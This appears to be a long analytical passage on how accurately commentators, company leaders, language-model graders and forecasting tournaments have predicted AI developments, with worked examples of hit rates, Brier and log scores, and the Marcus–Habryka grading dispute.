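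A 2023 prediction required an AI-generated song to enter the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The writers graded it correct, saying that one song had "already" done so and another had reached number 27 in Germany. They also graded as correct a prediction that AI agents would surpass people in complex games, citing two systems that "make progress in this direction". They broadened a prediction about acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds" in the next edition, then counted it as correct, although they say in their rules that they never edit the wording after publication.

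They can also be strict. They predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on AGI, and gave themselves only partial credit because Nvidia invested in several such companies. Removing the four doubtful hits and counting this one would leave 30 hits, or 43%. That is a little over four percentage points lower, well within the margin of error for 69 predictions. More predictions would shrink that margin but would not reduce the effect of lenient grading.

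Other commentators tend to give themselves higher scores. The venture capital firm Madrona gave itself 3.5 out of 5 for 2025 in its *2026* (2025), and the investor Tomasz Tunguz reports 7.85 out of 10 for the same year in *2026 predictions*. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. These commentators may have made easier predictions, but we can't tell from the totals because the lists have no questions in common.

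A hit rate also leaves out whatever the commentator failed to foresee. In *2025 tech predictions that came true and what we didn’t see coming* (2025), the news site Semafor judged its 2025 predictions "mostly right" but admitted that it had missed some of the year's biggest developments. A year earlier it had failed to anticipate the data center boom. Someone who relied on those lists would have been worse informed than the hit rate suggests.

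### Commentators who state probabilities

The newsletter Understanding AI, run by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, attaches a percentage to each prediction. He and his staff wrote nine of the forecasts in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), and invited contributors wrote the rest. These seven vary a good deal in how easily anyone can settle them:

| Prediction for 2026 | Confidence | Position in October 2026 |
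|---|---|---|
| Five big technology companies' capital spending exceeds $500 billion | 75% | Almost certain to come true |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both reach their revenue goals, $30 billion and $15 billion | 80% | Very likely to come true |
| The most text a leading general-purpose model can process at once stays around one million tokens (word fragments) | 80% | Open until the end of the year |
| US real GDP in the third quarter is no more than 3.5% above a year earlier | 90% | Open until the official figures |
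| AI completes 20-hour software tasks half the time | 55% | Perhaps impossible to settle |
| The "legal free-for-all" of the early AI boom is definitively over | 70% | No agreed test |
| AI causes no catastrophe | 90% | Open until the end of the year |

The two financial predictions are almost certain to come true, although the figures available so far are not calendar-year totals. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware reported that just four of the five companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August.

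The prediction about 20-hour tasks may well be true without anyone being able to confirm it. It relies on METR, an organisation that estimates the longest software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best model it had tested by then was already rated "at least 16 hours".

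Readers can use stated confidences to estimate in advance how many predictions will fail. The seven confidences in the table add up to 5.4, so one or two of the predictions should fail if the writers are well calibrated. Seven successes would hint that the newsletter's percentages were too low. It will take several years of grading to establish whether about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true. The early-2025 headlines in Understanding AI's *Sitemap* (2025) include no grading of earlier predictions, although such reviews usually appear at that time of year.

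People often state percentages without being calibrated. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges for one question, about how well AI would do in a programming contest, were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. He saw the same overconfidence on every question.

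Writers at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, also give probabilities but mostly ignore them when grading. Future Perfect's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) reports 19 correct forecasts, 4 incorrect and 2 undecided, for a "winning percentage" of .800 with each undecided forecast counted as half a win. The writers use the zero–one score, which considers only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%. For example, Dylan Matthews gave a 20% chance that Congress would pass a major tariff bill, and his forecast was graded correct because Congress passed none.

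Six of the forecasts about US politics gave probabilities of 20%, 5%, 30%, 10%, 25% and 40%, and none of the events happened. Their mean Brier score is 0.06. A forecaster who had said 49% every time would have scored 0.24, which is worse, but would also have been marked correct on all six. This method also records an error whenever an event with a 20% chance happens, even if the forecaster had the odds right.

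A total of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds. Someone whose probabilities on those six questions were exactly right would expect to be "correct" on 78% of them, because the forecasts are some distance from 50%.

Future Perfect defined its forecasts more carefully than most commentators. Its forecast on repeal of the Affordable Care Act listed five changes to the law and required at least three, so Matthews could explain why two sets of cuts did not meet the definition. But the total combines forecasts on every subject, including at least six on US politics, so it doesn't measure how well Future Perfect forecasts AI.

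### Rodney Brooks's long record

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions "held up pretty well", though he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He finds this ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 considered him very pessimistic.

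Brooks labels each prediction NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by that year) or NIML (not in my lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050). A NET prediction is right if the event doesn't happen before the given year, even if it never happens. Nine of the 14 predictions in his table on AI and robotics have no BY date, so much of his success there comes from forecasting no change. He acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), where he calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but still expects to check them off in the 2030s as "not wrong".

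A no-change forecast can be useful, though, when the audience expects change. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he remembers people taking great offense at his pessimism. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In mid-2026 he graded seven of his predictions for 2026 to 2028 before their deadlines. He conceded that he had been too optimistic in expecting regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but counted the other six as correct. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028. He had originally meant cars with no human help, but he relaxed the test to include services with remote operators, which made it harder for him to be right. Waymo, the market leader, had service in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

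Brooks's grades on AI software are more debatable. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea it would be them and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, and he explains in the January scorecard that they are built from the same kind of network with many more layers.

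Brooks also predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in use in 2025. He grades that prediction as too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own. But by then people were using chatbots that stored notes about them between conversations, so another grader might have counted the prediction as correct. Brooks's grading seems biased toward his view that the field is overhyped, even when that means denying himself a success.

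He has another category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose. The distinction is reasonable, but it also lets a skeptic keep counting a forecast as correct after the product is in use.

Most of his remaining dates are years away and concern physical machines. His record is good evidence that robots spread more slowly than their makers promise, but a poor guide to what next year's language models will do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and judged that most of them, including his own, had predicted progress that was too slow.

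### Transformer's predictions for 2026

Transformer's staff gave no probabilities for their nine predictions and few tests for judging them, so readers have to decide what would count as success. Their boldest prediction, that the AI bubble would deflate or pop, had not come true by early October. OpenAI's reported valuation was $830 billion when the managing editor, Jasper Jackson, made the prediction, and Reuters reported in September, citing Bloomberg, that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Jackson's next prediction, that a crash would damage much more than the AI industry, can be graded only if a crash happens.

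In the same article the newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, predicted that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would "continue to soar". He has been right so far. A boom followed by a crash before January would prove both men right, but otherwise the newsletter will have one correct prediction and one wrong one. Their disagreement is the most useful thing the two predictions offer a reader, and a combined hit rate would hide it. Hashim also expected talk of an AI slowdown to be over by the end of the year. Todd's review supports him on the pace of progress, though Todd begins it by saying that people usually complain that AI is overhyped.

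On politics, the newsletter predicted that progressives would campaign against AI. In the State of AI Report's account of 2026, opposition to data centers was a major campaign issue and critics of them won primaries. This fits the prediction, but the report doesn't show how many of those critics were progressives. The prediction about the industry's super PAC can't be graded until the November results are in.

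Jackson expected "world models", systems with an internal model of how their surroundings behave, to share "at least some of the spotlight" with language models. That was nearly true when he predicted it, since Brooks was already complaining on January 1 that lots of people were talking about them. The least serious prediction was that Billie Eilish, Charli XCX or Sabrina Carpenter would release a song about AI changing people's minds and relationships for the worse, and it is one of the clearest to test.

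## Commentary graded by others and by language models

An outside grader has less reason to be generous than the writer, but still has to decide what the writer meant. When someone else regraded Gary Marcus's predictions for 2024, their interpretation of what he meant cut his score by more than half.

### Marcus's predictions for 2024

In March 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year on Twitter. At the end of the year, he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, a "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite and scored it from 0 to 1, giving a total of 3.25 out of 7.

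| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Reading that favors Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023 | 0.35 | Count companies instead of models |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5) | 0 | GPT-5 is the test |
| Price wars | 1 | |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) for anyone | 0.8 | |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | |
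| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Pilot projects don't count |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Chipmakers don't count |

To check Marcus's prediction of 7–10 GPT-4-level models, Habryka used a list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems. The list covers models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, which he admitted is only a rough guide to ability. He counted more than 20, so he judged the prediction wrong. But the 20 models he named came from 11 developers. If Marcus meant competitors, as the phrase "split 7–10 ways" in his last prediction suggests, he missed by one. A grader who counted developers and doubted that the oil company Aramco's model matched GPT-4 would have marked him correct.

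Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become widespread. A commenter answered that people in Habryka's circle had been expecting dozens since mid-2023, based on how many chips Nvidia could make. Whether Marcus's number seemed high or low therefore depended on the audience. The commenter added that Marcus would have won the point with "7+".

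Marcus objected most to the zero for "no massive advance". He said nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that he had taken a risk by making it his yardstick. GPT-5 did not appear in 2024, although a prediction market had favored its release that year. Habryka gave more weight to the words before the parenthesis. He considered reasoning models the biggest advance since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Another commenter noted that, on Marcus's reading, the grade would have flipped if OpenAI had merely called one of its reasoning models GPT-5. That commenter leaned toward Habryka but thought half credit would be reasonable.

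Another commenter suggested that Marcus could have avoided the argument by predicting that no company would release a system in 2024 whose larger-scale training on text made it as big an improvement on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among the people he knew. Marcus would have lost most of the credit for boldness.

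The dispute about adoption is partly about how to read the phrase "modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka took it to mean adoption that is both modest and lasting. He set a demanding standard for the opposite, requiring adoption to be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. He decided that AI had met this standard because every company was trying to use it. Marcus replied that trying AI is not the same as adopting it, and pointed to surveys in which companies were disappointed with their returns. Habryka conceded that if the phrase means a modest amount of *lasting* adoption, nobody could grade it after one year.

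A commenter cited the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, in which adoption grew by about 78% a year, but adoption can grow that fast and still be modest. For example, a share that grows by 78% from 5% is still below 9%.

In judging the prediction of modest profits, Habryka included Nvidia, which he said earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on operations. Marcus had excluded chipmakers in his review, and a commenter who rejected most of Marcus's other objections agreed that he had clearly meant the companies that build models. Even on that reading, the prediction was not quite right, because by Marcus's own account most of those companies had lost money.

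If Marcus gets full marks on these four items and Habryka's scores stand on the other three, the total rises from 3.25 to 6.8, though very few facts would have to change. Both men accepted that OpenAI had announced o3 but not released GPT-5, and that Nvidia had prospered while the leading model developers spent more than they earned. They disagreed about how much reasoning models mattered, as did the commenters, one of whom thought these models failed in much the same ways as older ones.

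Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and offered to respond to a balanced study of his predictions going back to 1998. Habryka had already said that a total of 4 would be defensible and that 5 would be a stretch. One commenter was surprised to side with Marcus on almost every item, and remembered 2024 as a year of growing pessimism about language models. Even "price wars", which both men counted as correct, drew an objection from someone who pointed out that ChatGPT still cost $20 a month. (Another replied that $20 now bought a very different product.)

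### Marcus's lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, and his count of 16 correct out of 17 covers only the top group. He gives the total without grading the predictions individually. One of the 17 just reaffirms three earlier predictions about o3.

In 13 of the other 16 predictions, Marcus expected things to stay roughly as they were. For example, he predicted that AI models would earn little or no profit, that copyright lawsuits would go on, that AI would replace few or no radiologists, and that no humanoid robot would come close to Rosie, the robot housekeeper in *The Jetsons*. Nine of the 13 contain the word "continue". Nearly all of the 13 look correct, though one is hard to test: that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance on regulation. But a forecaster who gave each of them a 95% chance would have expected 12.35 to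 come true. Some of the predictions also overlap. In three separate items, Marcus predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and one technical breakthrough could have made all three wrong.

The remaining three predictions contradicted what prominent people were saying:

- AGI would not arrive in 2025. Elon Musk had forecast something close to it, and Marcus was right.
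- No single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet that Marcus had made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. This had a number and a deadline, and an outside grader agreed with him. Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but no set of four.
- AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". This was mostly right, though it depends on whether programming, where agents did well, is a narrow use.

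These three forecasts are better evidence of judgment than the other 13, and they show that Marcus was right to doubt some ambitious claims about 2025. But they are also forecasts of no change, so they don't test whether he can tell when a change is coming.

His total also leaves out the eight predictions he was less sure of, and at least one of those failed. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $150 billion in late 2024 to reportedly $830 billion when Transformer made its predictions for 2026. In another of the eight, Marcus predicted that neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, would become "much more prominent". At the end of the year he wrote only that it was "starting to rise".

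Predicting what investors will do is a recurring weakness in Marcus's record. In his review of 2024, he admitted he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that OpenAI would get another big funding round. For 2026, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". OpenAI is now reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Marcus had added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so higher valuations don't strictly refute him, but a peak in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a valuation two-thirds higher in 2026.

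His other predictions for 2026 have done better so far, or can't easily fail:

| Prediction for 2026 | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Holding, on Marcus's own definition |
| Domestic humanoid robots will be "all demo and very little product" | No threshold for "very little" |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | Likely, but no measure |
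| AI will be an issue in the US midterm elections for the first time | Correct, at least for data centers |
| Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI | No sign of it, and no deadline |

Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, but several had done so during 2025. Taylor's collection includes one person who saw "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026, and another who thought AGI more likely than not that year. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the argument continued in September, when Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI.

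The verdict on the midterms is based on the State of AI Report's account of the campaigns. The Associated Press reported in late September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Marcus also predicted that his 2026 list would be less accurate than his 2025 list, because the field had become more open to new ideas. He would be right about that if his other predictions for 2026 did badly.

### Three claims by company leaders

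Chief executives make bolder claims than Marcus does, and other people usually grade those claims from a paraphrase. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy judged three such claims about 2025 false, but its versions differ from the originals in ways that affect the verdicts.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That made his deadline September 2025 at the latest, but the Centre wrongly reported it as the end of the year. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and people often repeat that as a firm forecast too.

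He did not say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, charitably assumed that he meant Anthropic's. A month after the deadline, it estimated that AI wrote around half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably nearer to 90% than 50% if single-use scripts are also counted. Redwood Research thought the prediction looked substantially worse if it was meant to cover all professional programming.

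Amodei nevertheless claimed in October that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of "many teams" but "not uniformly". Redwood Research observed that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that the prediction had come true and that AI was advancing quickly.

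The prediction was right about the direction of change but missed the date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't establish that the share has reached 90%. The figure is also weak evidence about productivity. Redwood Research guessed that a team whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

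Redwood Research also estimated the size of the error. It interpreted "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Its writer had expected failure and guessed that their own full forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit on the log score. A one-bit advantage means giving twice the probability to what happened, which here is 70% instead of 35%. This comparison somewhat favors the writer, who had not published such a forecast beforehand.

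Marcus quotes Elon Musk guessing in April 2024 that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". That deadline passed at the end of 2025. Taylor graded a similar Musk statement "mostly false", and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A chatbot can recall more law than any lawyer and still fail at something a child can do, so the grade depends on which abilities "smarter" covers.

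During 2025 Musk restated the forecast for "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure", so the new deadline is the end of 2026. He had raised the standard and become more confident, whereas a forecaster should normally become less confident as a deadline approaches without the event. People still argue over whether the best systems amount to AGI, and nothing so far suggests that they meet this harder test.

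In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that these might "materially change the output of companies". The Centre's version, that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, drops the "may" and adds "fully autonomous". Readers reasonably took Altman to mean that this was likely, and he must have expected them to, even though a statement that something may happen can't, strictly speaking, turn out false.

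Newport concludes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this had not happened. He describes ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a menu on a real estate website. He also acknowledges that agents had become impressively good at programming. Because programmers are part of the workforce, someone who took "the first AI agents" literally could call Altman half right, but the claim about companies' output would still need evidence.

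More large companies are clearly using agents than when Altman's deadline passed, but the evidence that agents have materially changed what companies produce remains weak. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%.

### Grading only the loudest claims

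AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three claims as misses. The site's operators set out to record "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 they had recorded 11 and settled five, of which one came true. In a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

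One success in five is a hit rate of 20%, but with so few predictions the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 62%. The choice of predictions is a bigger problem, because claims attract attention by being surprising, and surprising claims fail more often than ordinary ones. If the operators added Marcus's 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and accepted his count of 16 correct, the total would rise to 17 successes in 22, or 77%. Because the hit rate depends so much on which predictions are included, neither figure represents AI commentary in general.

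Taylor acknowledges the same bias in her own collection, since people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. She graded 12 predictions about 2025 and judged only the one by Marcus correct. Another was partly correct, nine expected too much too soon, and one, her own, underestimated progress. One of the nine predicted that a system would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, but the best score she found was 37.2%. The bias helps explain why most of the predictions she collected were too fast, while Todd found that most forecasts of AI progress had been too slow.

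A grader can also bias a record by choosing the test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger tests this prediction by asking whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks it as a miss because their number in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Those figures show that his career advice was bad, but not whether software read scans better than radiologists did in 2021, as he had predicted. Two language models checked the verdict separately and agreed with it, but graders who apply the same unsuitable test will usually agree.

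Graders have to check all of a commentator's predictions, or a random sample of them, to avoid a bias toward attention-grabbing claims. The Hamilton College students did this by hand for 26 pundits. A reader of Taylor's list suggested that a program could do it for the 100 most influential AI commentators.

### Grading by language models

Schnurr (2025) had already built something similar for *All-In*, a podcast whose four hosts talk about technology, markets and politics. His system works in several steps:

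1. It transcribes each episode and identifies the speakers from their voices.
2. A language model extracts each prediction, with the exact quotation, a tidier summary and topic labels.
3. After a validation step, a model searches the web and gives a verdict with citations. The prediction is right, wrong, ambiguous or too early to judge.

Most of the hosts did little better than chance by this method. David Friedberg had the best record overall, and David Sacks had the best on AI. Jason Calacanis's score rose from 40% correct in 2020 to 68% in 2025.

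To look for bias, Schnurr had two models from rival companies, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions. They agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who each mark half the predictions right at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(0.89 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.78

where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good, but the 89% covers only verdicts of right and wrong, so it omits the predictions that a model found too ambiguous to call. Those are the ones on which Habryka and Marcus would have argued.

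When the models disagreed, Grok was more likely to be the one that graded a prediction "wrong". If it did so every time, the overall hit rate would be 11 percentage points lower under Grok's grading than under GPT-5.1's. A host near 50% could then be better or worse than a coin flip, depending on which model did the grading. The grades could also be politically biased, although Schnurr offers reassurance that the two models gave the same number of "right" verdicts on political predictions. The totals could match even if the models favored different politicians, and models that learned from similar text may share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

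Agreement between the models also can't detect mistakes made before grading. If the system attributes a remark to the wrong host, or takes a joke for a prediction, both models will grade a prediction that the host never made. A summary can also drop a "may" and make a podcast host sound more certain than they were, as the Centre did with Altman.

The apparent improvement over time may also be misleading. Many predictions from 2020 have had years to come true or fail, while the 2025 predictions that a model could already grade that November were mostly about the near future and may have been easier. Calacanis may have improved, but a fair test would compare predictions with similar deadlines.

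A language model can also grade people who never thought of themselves as forecasters. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes using GPT-5.1 to grade comments posted in December 2015 on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. According to his project page, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), grading 930 discussions cost about $60, or six and a half cents each, far less than a team of students would cost.

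The grades, however, measure something broader than forecasting. The project's *Hall of Fame* (2025) gives one commenter an A+ for being "clear-eyed" about the complexity of the programming language Go, which is analysis rather than prediction. The model also had information about how the following decade turned out, so it could easily have treated a remark that happened to match events as foresight. Another model could check for this by picking out the predictions and writing a test for each before it is given the outcomes.

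Automated graders also sometimes misapply their own rules. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) published a scorecard for 32 forecasts that an AI system had generated for his site, World Monitor. He withdrew the figures in October 2026 after an audit found errors in the scoring. Anyone who relies on machine grades should have a person check a random sample against the original recordings or articles. If 11 grades in a sample of 100 were wrong, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 6% and 19%.

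## Tournaments and forecasting platforms on AI

Habryka and Marcus argued mostly about what Marcus had meant. In a tournament, organisers write the questions beforehand and participants give numerical forecasts, so a failed forecast is harder to explain away. Many forecasts about what AI systems can do have failed, mostly because progress was faster than expected.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

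From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to see whether people who disagreed about these threats could persuade one another, and whether accurate short-run forecasters held different views about the long run. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

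Four of the 38 were about well-known tests of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the result that occurred:

| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and physics | 7.2% | 25% |
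| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold level | Proofs set for the world's best high school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all of these results unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on several benchmarks, and the actual scores were at the far upper end of the range they had considered possible. The two results partly overlap because both include the MATH benchmark.

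Scores on the four tests are also correlated, because a general improvement in language models raises all of them. The participants therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500, but those figures would be accurate only if the tests were independent.

### The Olympiad under two scoring rules

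The tournament asked when an AI would win gold at the Olympiad, so the superforecasters' low probability for 2025 was a mistake about timing and didn't mean they thought it would never happen. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result by an experimental language model. According to the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access.

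| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Log score | −3.77 | −2.45 |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log score if no AI had won gold | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, for the experts. The worst possible score is 1, so both groups look almost equally wrong, even though the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The log score reflects that ratio directly, because the difference between the experts' −2.45 and the superforecasters' −3.77 is 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7.

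The ratio matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast. The fair odds against gold are about 11 to 1 using the experts' probability and about 42 to 1 using the superforecasters'. At 20 to 1, a bet on an AI winning gold was therefore worth taking for someone who believed the experts, but not for someone who believed the superforecasters.

One event can't establish that 8.6% was the better estimate, since both groups said gold probably wouldn't happen. But the experts risked little by giving a higher number. If no AI had won gold, their log score would have been only 0.07 worse than the superforecasters'. In the long run, they would score better if events like this happened more than about once in 21 times.

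### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

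The superforecasters therefore probably did better than the experts on other subjects, likely including climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

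In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may have shared a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot of change in their own field, as Tetlock's specialists did when they overestimated political change. The tournament results are consistent with both explanations, and a reader in 2022 would have had trouble knowing which group of experts to believe.

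Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's scores therefore don't support either the people who worry most about AI or those who worry least. The test is weak, though, because luck strongly affects who ranks as accurate on 38 questions, and most of the questions were not about AI.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%, a larger relative gap than on the Olympiad question.

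### What the median can and can't fix

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. Taking a median is very little work, but it requires forecasts from several people, so a single commentator cannot get this gain.

The median helps because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose five forecasters predict that an AI will score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on a benchmark. If the result is 50%, their errors average 12 points and the median has no error. If the result is 80%, their errors average 30 points and the median is also off by 30, because everyone's forecast was too low.

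The gain of one standard deviation was measured across all 38 questions. It was probably smaller on the four AI tests, since the low probabilities suggest that most participants erred in the same direction. Extremizing, the adjustment that helped win the IARPA tournament, would have made the Olympiad forecast worse by moving it from 2.3% even closer to zero.

### No-change and trend forecasts as rivals

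Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

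A forecaster who always predicts no change can win a tournament overall while failing on AI. In a hypothetical tournament with 20 yes-or-no questions, 18 are about unlikely events, such as a nuclear attack, and none of these happen. The other two are about whether an AI will reach a score that none has reached before, and both times one does.

| | Always says 25% | Always says 0% (no change) |
|---|---|---|
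| Brier score on each of the 18 quiet questions | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Brier score on each of the two AI questions | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Mean over all 20 | 0.1125 | 0.10 |

The no-change forecaster has the better mean despite getting the worst possible score on both AI questions. A reader who wanted to know about AI would do better to listen to the other participant. (Under the log score the no-change forecaster would lose outright, with an infinite penalty.)

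The result also depends on which questions the organisers choose. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, tested a rule that always predicted "no" on the yes-or-no questions of Hypermind, a play-money forecasting site that deals mostly with politics. The answer was "no" 62% of the time. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, the rule got 0.767, far worse than the 0.500 for saying 50% every time, because it gave "no" a probability of 100%. Giving "no" a probability of 62% every time would have scored 0.471.

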